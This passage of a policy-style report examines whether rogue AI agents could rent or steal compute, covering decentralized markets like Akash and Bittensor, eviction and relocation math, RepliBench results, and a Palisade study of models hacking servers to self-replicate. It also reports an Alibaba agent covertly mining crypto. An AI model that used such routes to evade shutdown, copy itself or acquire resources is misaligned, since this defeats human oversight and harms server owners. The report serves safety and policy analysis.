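Like one of those validators, and unlike Solana as a whole, a program running on Akash goes offline if its host shuts it down, unless the renter has paid for a second copy. But Hetzner could easily find the validators on its servers, because Solana validators publish their internet addresses to find one another, and anyone could look up which addresses belonged to Hetzner. An AI agent does not have to announce itself, so a data center that banned rogue agents would first have to find them.

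### Internet carriers

A carrier can cut off a program without touching the machine. Complaints about spam or hacking usually go to the company responsible for the IP address, which passes them down to its customer. According to *My service was suspended due to an abuse claim*, the small hosting company SolidVPS forwards complaints from its upstream provider and gives the customer 24 hours to reply. If the customer doesn't, its system automatically suspends the service. Larger companies can act faster. Akamai's *Acceptable Use Policy* allows the company, which runs a worldwide network of servers, to block or delete material or suspend a service immediately, with advance notice "where appropriate."

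On Akash, a complaint about a renter's traffic would normally reach the provider, because the traffic comes from the provider's IP address. The provider then has to weigh that renter's payments against the risk of losing the connection its other renters use. Most providers would presumably evict the renter, which they can do without knowing who the renter is.

Renters who run a public website can also lose its address when they move. Akash services normally get a web address under the provider's own domain, according to Akash Network, so visitors cannot use that address after the lease ends. Renters can register their own domain and point it at each new machine, but the registrar can suspend that domain. This matters much less to an agent that only sends requests to other people's websites.

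### Companies that hold the account

When a customer pays for Akash Console by card, Overclock Labs can probably stop their programs as quickly as the customer can, because Console holds the wallet that controls those programs. Trial programs stop after 24 hours anyway, according to Akash Network's *Using Console with Your Wallet*. Overclock Labs does not have this control when customers hold their own keys.

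Overclock Labs has more control over the home GPUs in the Homenode program. The program's terms let the company terminate an owner's account and remove the device without notice. The GPUs reach the market through regional clusters, so anyone renting one of these GPUs depends on its owner, the owner's home internet connection and Overclock Labs.

Chutes, Lium, Targon and Render's Dispersed normally serve customers through accounts, so a suspended customer is in much the same position as one at a conventional GPU marketplace. TensorDock, for example, reserves the right to suspend accounts or slow their connections for excessive bandwidth use.

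### Hosts of images and weights

If a registry deletes a container image, copies already running can continue, but new providers cannot download it. Most programs on Golem use Golem Factory's registry.

Popular open weights are the easiest to replace because many people have copies. An agent's own notes and files may exist in only one or two places, so losing them would do more damage than losing the model.

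Networks without a central host can also restrict files. IPFS, a system that finds files by their hash instead of their location, has a shared blocklist called Bad Bits for material such as malware and copyright violations. The discussion paper *blocklist governance* favors lists that no central body controls and that each operator may override. Operators who follow such a list stop serving the files on it, but anyone else with a copy can still share them.

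### Subnet owners on Bittensor

A subnet's owner can abandon it. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor and abandoned its three subnets, including Templar, which had trained Covenant-72B, and Basilica, a market for renting GPUs. Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15 percent within two hours.

The company's founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre," according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending token rewards to the subnets, among other things. Steeves denied having that power, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). By this account, Steeves had sold some of the subnets' tokens because the subnets were not running. Selling a subnet's tokens lowers its rewards no matter who sells them. His sales came to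 less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams.

The public evidence does not settle that dispute, but Steeves did not answer Dare's claim about who controls network upgrades, which need signatures from a group of three. *Covenant AI exits Bittensor over governance concerns*, a Cointelegraph article reposted by index.vn, reports that Bittensor's governance documents describe this "Triumvirate" as Opentensor Foundation employees with root permissions, the highest level of access, alongside a larger senate. A few people therefore appear able to change the rules for every subnet.

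None of them can log in to a miner's computer and stop a program, so their influence is mostly financial. FalconX's *State of Bittensor*, whose author owns a business that tracks subnets, reports concern that other startups will use Bittensor's rewards to build a product and then leave, as Covenant did.

Bittensor's developers are trying to make subnets less dependent on their owners. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports that Steeves proposed reviving a delayed plan to let token holders elect the team that manages a subnet's settings. Chutes says it already uses a smart contract to prevent one founder from acting alone, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*. Such a contract can keep a subnet from losing its management overnight, but it does not keep a website online or oblige miners to stay.

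### Trusting the owner of the machine

These markets spread supply among many owners and let people pay without a bank, but each renter still has to trust the owner of the machine. *SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI, lists Tendermint as the method Akash relies on for security. Tendermint is the voting procedure Akash's validators use to agree on blocks. It protects the record of leases and payments, but has no effect on what a provider does with the renter's program or data.

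Lui and colleagues add that decentralization can weaken security, because some participants protect their machines better than others. A customer of a large cloud company also has to trust the machine's owner, but that company has a reputation to lose and a contract that courts will enforce. An Akash renter may know only the provider's name and record. Payment goes out block by block, so the renter's money is fairly safe, but the data and the program are not.

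Secure chips (TEEs) reduce this problem by hiding the program from the machine's owner. *Performance Analysis of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Networks and Centralized Clouds* (von der Assen, Killer and colleagues, 2024) argues that they remove the need to trust the people who run the machines. Two of the four researchers belong to the association behind Acurast, a network that runs small jobs on the secure chips in people's phones. The argument holds for secrecy as long as the chip resists attack, but it doesn't apply to availability, because the owner can still close the lease, disconnect the cable or cut the power. Anything held only in the protected memory is then lost.

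Even when a TEE hides the program, the provider can see the renter's wallet address, the amount of traffic and where it goes, and any complaints it receives. The provider can evict a renter on this information alone, because it does not have to prove anything before closing a lease, and an anonymous renter would find it hard to sue.

### Can the renter simply move?

Defenders of these markets can reply that a renter doesn't need to trust any one owner for long. A court order against a provider in Germany does not bind one in Brazil. A new lease on Akash usually takes only a few minutes, and an evicted renter keeps the unspent deposit. The validators that left Hetzner showed that even a thousand customers can move when forced out at once. Such networks can also spread across many countries. In one small example, von der Assen and colleagues sent 121 jobs to Acurast, all of which succeeded,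 and traced them to 30 locations in 14 countries.

Those jobs only had to fetch a web page, which any phone can do. A large language model is harder to move. A simple formula shows how much each removal costs the renter:

share of time running = R ÷ (R + D)

R is the average time before someone removes the program, and D is the time it takes to get it running again. Suppose providers remove an agent once a day, and the agent runs Kimi K2.5, whose weights take up about 600 gigabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, downloading them takes 80 minutes. With another 10 minutes to place the order and start the program, D is 1.5 hours:

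24 ÷ (24 + 1.5) = 94 percent

Reloading the weights is a nuisance but not a serious obstacle. With gpt-oss-20b, a 14-gigabyte model, the whole move would take about 12 minutes, and the agent would run 99 percent of the time.

The share falls to 25 percent if the agent has to wait three days for another server with eight H200s. Such waits are plausible on Akash, which has only about eight of these servers, most of them busy at peak times. According to Akash Network, an order can fail to match any provider because of the GPU model, the number of GPUs in one machine or the price. Scarcity also makes enforcement easier, because investigators looking for a large model would have only a few owners to contact, while a small model could be on any of several hundred machines.

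Faster removal also helps. If providers found the agent within an hour each time, Kimi would run 40 percent of the time and gpt-oss-20b 83 percent, even if a free server were always available.

The formula assumes that someone is ready to rent a replacement. A program that has stopped cannot do this itself, so it depends on a person, or a program running elsewhere, with access to the money and the saved files. Running copies with several providers at once would avoid the interruption, but someone would also have to host whatever the copies use to share data.

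An agent evicted by one provider can move to another with little loss. But if its wallet is empty, each copy stops when its deposit runs out, regardless of the country or the agreed notice period. Anyone who can freeze or seize the agent's funds can therefore do more to shut it down than any single provider.

Moving also works only if the next provider accepts the renter. A renter who keeps the same wallet is easy to follow on the public ledger. Companies already sell tools for checking wallet addresses, and TRM Labs advertises one in *Akash (AKT)*. A new wallet looks like a new customer, unless someone can trace the payment that funded it.

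Conventional clouds also have trouble with abusers who return under another name. *Terminate an Account*, a working document from the American standards agency NIST, describes how a cloud company should close a customer's account but does not cover how to recognize an abuser who opens a new one. A conventional company can at least compare the new customer's card and contact details with the old ones. An Akash provider can check only the wallet, the container image and the program's behavior, and may never have dealt with the renter before. The shared database that Murty proposed would help only partly, because it would list applications rather than renters.

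## Would closing these markets deny a rogue agent compute?

Closing Akash, Golem and similar markets would probably deny a rogue agent very little compute today. These markets have few GPUs, and some conventional hosts also accept cryptocurrency and ask for little identification. An agent can also do without a GPU by paying a company that runs the model for its answers. The decentralized markets would matter more if all other sellers started checking identities.

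### Where else an agent could go

Akash averaged 334 GPUs in early 2026. According to its filing for a stock market listing, CoreWeave had more than 250,000 at the end of 2024, about 750 times as many. Even if the other decentralized networks together had 20 times as many GPUs as Akash, the total would be less than 3 percent of CoreWeave's.

An agent could not rent most of CoreWeave's GPUs, because large customers have reserved them under long contracts. It would need a seller who has a free machine and accepts payment without asking for a name.

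| Source | What the agent needs | Who can cut it off | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies | An account, a working card and usually approval to use GPUs | The cloud company | Identity and payment checks |
| Smaller GPU hosts | A login, and a card or crypto | The host | Finding a free machine |
| Decentralized markets | A wallet on Akash or Golem, usually an account elsewhere | The machine's owner | Few data-center GPUs |
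| Purchased hardware | Money and a person to install it | That person, or the internet carrier | Needs human help |
| Inference bought by the token | A small server, and an account or wallet | The inference company | The company can refuse requests |
| Compromised machines | The skill to break into a server with a GPU | The server's owner | Few suitable servers |

An agent that bought its own hardware would not need a hosting provider. The RTX 5090, which can run gpt-oss-20b, launched at $1,999, less than five months' rent at the rate Overclock Labs budgeted. Shops have often charged more, and the rest of the computer costs extra. The agent would also need a person to install the card. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. The agent would then depend on whoever houses the computer, because that person could still switch it off.

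### Its own weights or a company's model

An agent that has its own copy of the model weights can run on any suitable machine it can get. If it instead calls a company's model, it hosts only the surrounding software, which fits on a server costing a few dollars a month. If the company refuses its requests, the agent cannot plan another step, even though the server keeps running.

A provider's refusal to serve an agent matters most when the model is closed, because only the developer and a few partners sell access to it. With an open-weight model, the agent can usually find another company that runs the same one. It could also rent a GPU and run the model itself, but for a single agent using Kimi K2.5 that costs about 50 times as much as buying tokens, so an agent short of money would buy tokens. Closing the decentralized markets would remove AkashML and Chutes, but Moonshot and many other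 companies would still sell tokens from open models.

An inference company can also notice a rogue agent more easily than a GPU host can, because it receives every prompt. A host normally sees only that a container is busy and where its traffic goes. Some inference companies promise not to keep prompts, so they would have trouble investigating afterward.

### Automaton, an agent that pays its own bills

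Conway Research's *Automaton*, an experimental open-source agent from February 2026, shows how these dependencies work in practice. It creates its own crypto wallet and pays for its server and model in stablecoins. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. If it has money to spare, it can fund a new wallet and start a "child" agent on another rented server.

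Automatons run on Conway Cloud, which Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* describes as selling Linux servers and inference without an account or identity check. Bankless, a crypto news site, had not verified that the service worked at any meaningful scale. Conway Cloud is not a decentralized market, and the project's founder, who goes by Sigil, announced the purchase of more physical servers for it. In early 2026 it offered Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5, of which only Kimi K2.5 has open weights.

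Conway Research promotes the agent as "sovereign," but the people who run Conway Cloud could presumably stop every Automaton on it. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could refuse an Automaton's requests for their models, and the issuer of its stablecoins could freeze them. Starting child agents doesn't help much, because each child has a separate wallet but rents from the same company. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents automatically set aside part of their revenue to rent GPU time on decentralized markets, but Automaton's developers used their own servers instead.

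There is no good public evidence that any Automaton has covered its costs. The clearest figures are secondhand, from *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*. Its author, a developer writing as vmxd, reviewed the code of a project that matches Automaton's description and found a user's report of a 14-day run. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on inference and earned nothing. It had set itself tasks such as writing repeated batches of sales proposals, with no customers to send them to. vmxd thought the software was well made but concluded that a wallet solves only the problem of spending money, not earning it.

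Another account, *Surviving as an AI Agent*, was published by Tiphis and is signed by an agent named Fortune Cat. It says the agent had been running on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours, had about $7.61 left, and had started 371 child agents, all of which had stopped. The post recommends several ways to earn money but gives no earnings figures, and ends by asking for tips.

An agent not connected with Conway did little better, according to *79 days 2370 spent 50 earned*. It had a budget of $30 a day and earned $50 in 79 days. Most of its problems were with the places where it tried to sell its work. One website suspended its account, another limited how often it could post, and a job market for agents rejected all its bids.

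These are a few anecdotes about models from early 2026 or before, and anyone with a profitable agent has reason to keep quiet about it. Qu and colleagues also cite a 2025 test in which the agent Manus succeeded at 2.5 percent of complete freelance projects. Much stronger models have come out since. But so far the known agents have had more trouble finding customers than finding servers, so restricting servers would not have changed much for them.

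Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin also criticized Automaton, saying that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between people and AI. He wanted Ethereum to provide guardrails instead. The developer Nader Dabit defended the project as the kind of odd experiment that has often moved crypto forward.

### Can models rent machines by themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured the separate skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in 2025, has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining money and computing power, installing copies on new machines, and keeping them running. AISI ran the tests in an isolated environment and, where possible, simulated services such as cloud companies and payment processors.

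AISI tested seven models. The best had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families, though on only nine in their hardest versions. That is a fairly low bar, since a model with a 7 percent chance on each independent attempt would pass it:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52 percent

Renting a machine was one of the easier parts. The models could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose a server of the right size and make crypto payments. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But every model failed a simple identity check, and they struggled to install copies that kept running. Some failures may have understated their abilities, because models sometimes ended a task early or refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

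Scores have risen quickly. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models were still best at getting money and machines and weakest at installing and maintaining copies. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where an agent must complete every step in order without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that a model with a perfect score might still be unable to copy itself in practice, or might never try.

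RepliBench gives some support for closing markets that don't check identity, because models from early 2025 could rent a server but could not pass a seller's identity check. AISI expected that obstacle to weaken as models got better at generating images. An agent that failed the check could also have gone to a conventional host that didn't require one. These results are more than a year old and probably understate what current models can do.

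### Taking machines instead of renting them

An agent that breaks into other people's servers doesn't need a seller. Air, Volkov and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested whether models could do this in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They gave a model one instruction and the address of a server with a deliberate security flaw. The model had to break in, copy a model's weights and the agent software to the server, and start them. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

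| Model that ran the attack | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate | Weights it copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% | Its own |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 19% | Its own |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 2 | 6% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 29 | 81% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0 | 0% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |
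| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 12 | 33% | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B |

The rates leave out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so only 7 percent of all its runs produced a working copy. But refusals offer weak protection with open-weight models because, as Air and colleagues point out, anyone can train the refusals away.

Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because their weights stay on company computers, so they installed an open-weight model, Qwen, instead. If Anthropic or OpenAI had cut off the original agent, it would have stopped, but the copy of Qwen would have kept running on the other server.

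In another test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one rented server to three more, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. The four servers were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Three had a single A100 each, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and the other had an H100.

The targets were much easier to break into than a well-run server. Each had one simple flaw and no firewall or intrusion alarm, and the researchers told the model where to find it. They also made sure each target had a suitable GPU. Few servers open to the internet have one, and Air and colleagues think that finding suitable GPU servers that a model could break into is probably the main bottleneck.

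A rough calculation shows how much this scarcity matters. Qu and colleagues note that a group of agents persists only if it starts copies faster than others shut them down. For agents that spread by breaking in, each copy produces on average:

new copies = suitable targets found per day × success rate × days before removal

Suppose each copy finds one suitable target a day, succeeds a third of the time and runs for ten days, the median time Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intrusion. Each copy would then produce 3.3 new ones, and the group would grow quickly. If each copy found a suitable target only once a month, it would produce 0.11 new copies, and the group would die out. The success rate on defended servers would also be lower than a third. Server owners can therefore reduce the computing power an agent can steal by repairing known flaws and looking for unexplained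 GPU use. Closing a rental market would not reduce it, and might lead some agents that could no longer rent to steal instead.

### Is buying compute easy to block?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, considered these routes together in a threat model published in November 2024. METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents acquiring computing power on a large scale, but the researchers involved disagreed about how likely this was.

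Other AI safety researchers have debated the same question online. One side argues that it is hard to stop an agent from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from spending the money on GPUs, and that an agent becomes easier to find as it runs more machines. These researchers also argue that rogue agents would fall behind the leading AI companies, which have vastly more computing power, and that if governments could agree to slow those companies down, they could surely agree to restrict rogue agents too.

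The other side replies that too many GPUs are already in circulation, from gaming cards to data-center chips, and too many sellers ask buyers no questions. One participant had recently rented 24 H100s, in three servers of eight, without an identity check. Overclock Labs wanted to pay to keep the same number on Akash for a year. Agents could also recruit people to buy hardware for them, and if they worked in many small, separate groups, the police might find one group without finding the rest.

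Those who think rogue agents would be hard to eliminate concede that governments could keep them away from most of the world's GPUs, and that this would get easier as newer chips came under tighter control. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a small surviving group would matter. It might not matter much if the danger is that rogue agents would compete with the leading companies, but it could matter a great deal during an agreed slowdown, when the agents could keep improving after the companies had stopped.

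The strongest models would be the hardest to hide. One participant's estimate imagined a model with 10 trillion parameters, ten times the size of Kimi K2.5, spread over 20 servers with eight H100s each. Ordinary data-center connections would be just about fast enough to link them. At the March 2026 price for one-year contracts, the rent would be:

160 × $2.35 × 730 hours ≈ $274,000 a month

No seller on Akash could supply that, because even all 120 data-center GPUs in Overclock Labs' renewal plan would not be enough. An agent of this size would need a large conventional host, which would want to know its customer for commercial reasons alone.

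METR has since studied a source of computing power outside these markets. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies monitor them. METR asked whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust, and it expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

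This draws attention to the companies themselves, where an agent would already have strong weights and plenty of GPUs without renting any. It does not replace the 2024 threat model, which was about agents acquiring computing power outside the companies. The assessment also had limits, since companies could withdraw without anyone knowing and could remove private details, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor important to its conclusions.

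A smaller incident supports the same conclusion. Marino and Juels mention an agent under development at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, that opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

### Is access to crypto the real danger?

Marino and Juels see the problem in the means of payment rather than the market. They argue that the ability to use cryptocurrency and smart contracts should itself count as a dangerous capability, AI evaluators' term for a skill that could lead to serious harm. Evaluators already treat the ability to acquire resources this way. Because crypto is easy to exchange for goods and services, they see almost no difference between acquiring crypto and acquiring resources, including the computing power an agent needs to copy itself. A smart contract can also guarantee payment, so someone selling computing power has less reason to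 ask who is buying and may never learn that the buyer is an AI agent.

Allen and colleagues give the wallet less weight, noting that agents have also used conventional financial services through software and that a wallet does not make a model more intelligent. This is a fair point about agents with owners, who can open accounts for them. A rogue agent has nobody to do that, so crypto makes a larger difference to it. But the agent still has to earn the crypto, and the Automaton user's $0 suggests that earning it is the harder part.

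Marino and Juels acknowledge that freezable stablecoins and traceable payments weaken their argument. They want developers to test models for these abilities before release, and they suggest spending limits, wallets that need a second signature from a person, and human approval for unusual payments. An agent that created its own wallet could avoid the spending limits and the second signature, and it could hold a token that no issuer can freeze.

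If they are right, closing Akash and Golem would cut off only one of the things an agent can buy. The agent could still use the same tokens to pay for a server at a conventional host or for inference.

### What a closure would change

The effect of a closure depends on what other sellers do. If conventional hosts keep accepting crypto and an email address, an agent shut out of Akash can use one of them the same day. It might be better off, because those hosts are more likely to have an H100 available.

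Suppose instead that every conventional host and inference company had to verify its customers. Akash and Golem would then be the easiest legal way for an agent with no identity to get a machine. At early 2026 levels, Akash would have room for perhaps 50 copies of gpt-oss-120b on an average day, or a couple of hundred copies of a smaller model. Closing it would remove that capacity and, perhaps more importantly, stop the market from growing to meet the new demand. Providers would otherwise have a reason to add machines, because they could charge more once anonymous customers could not rent elsewhere.

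Closing these markets completely would be difficult, because anyone can copy the software and providers in many countries can run it. Identity checks by the providers with the largest servers would be more practical. About eight machines on Akash can run a model like Kimi K2.5, and the network subsidizes most or all of them. Akash's token holders could require providers to check their customers' identities to receive the subsidy. Anyone with a crypto wallet could still rent gaming cards and run small models on them, but an agent could also run those models on a card bought in a shop.
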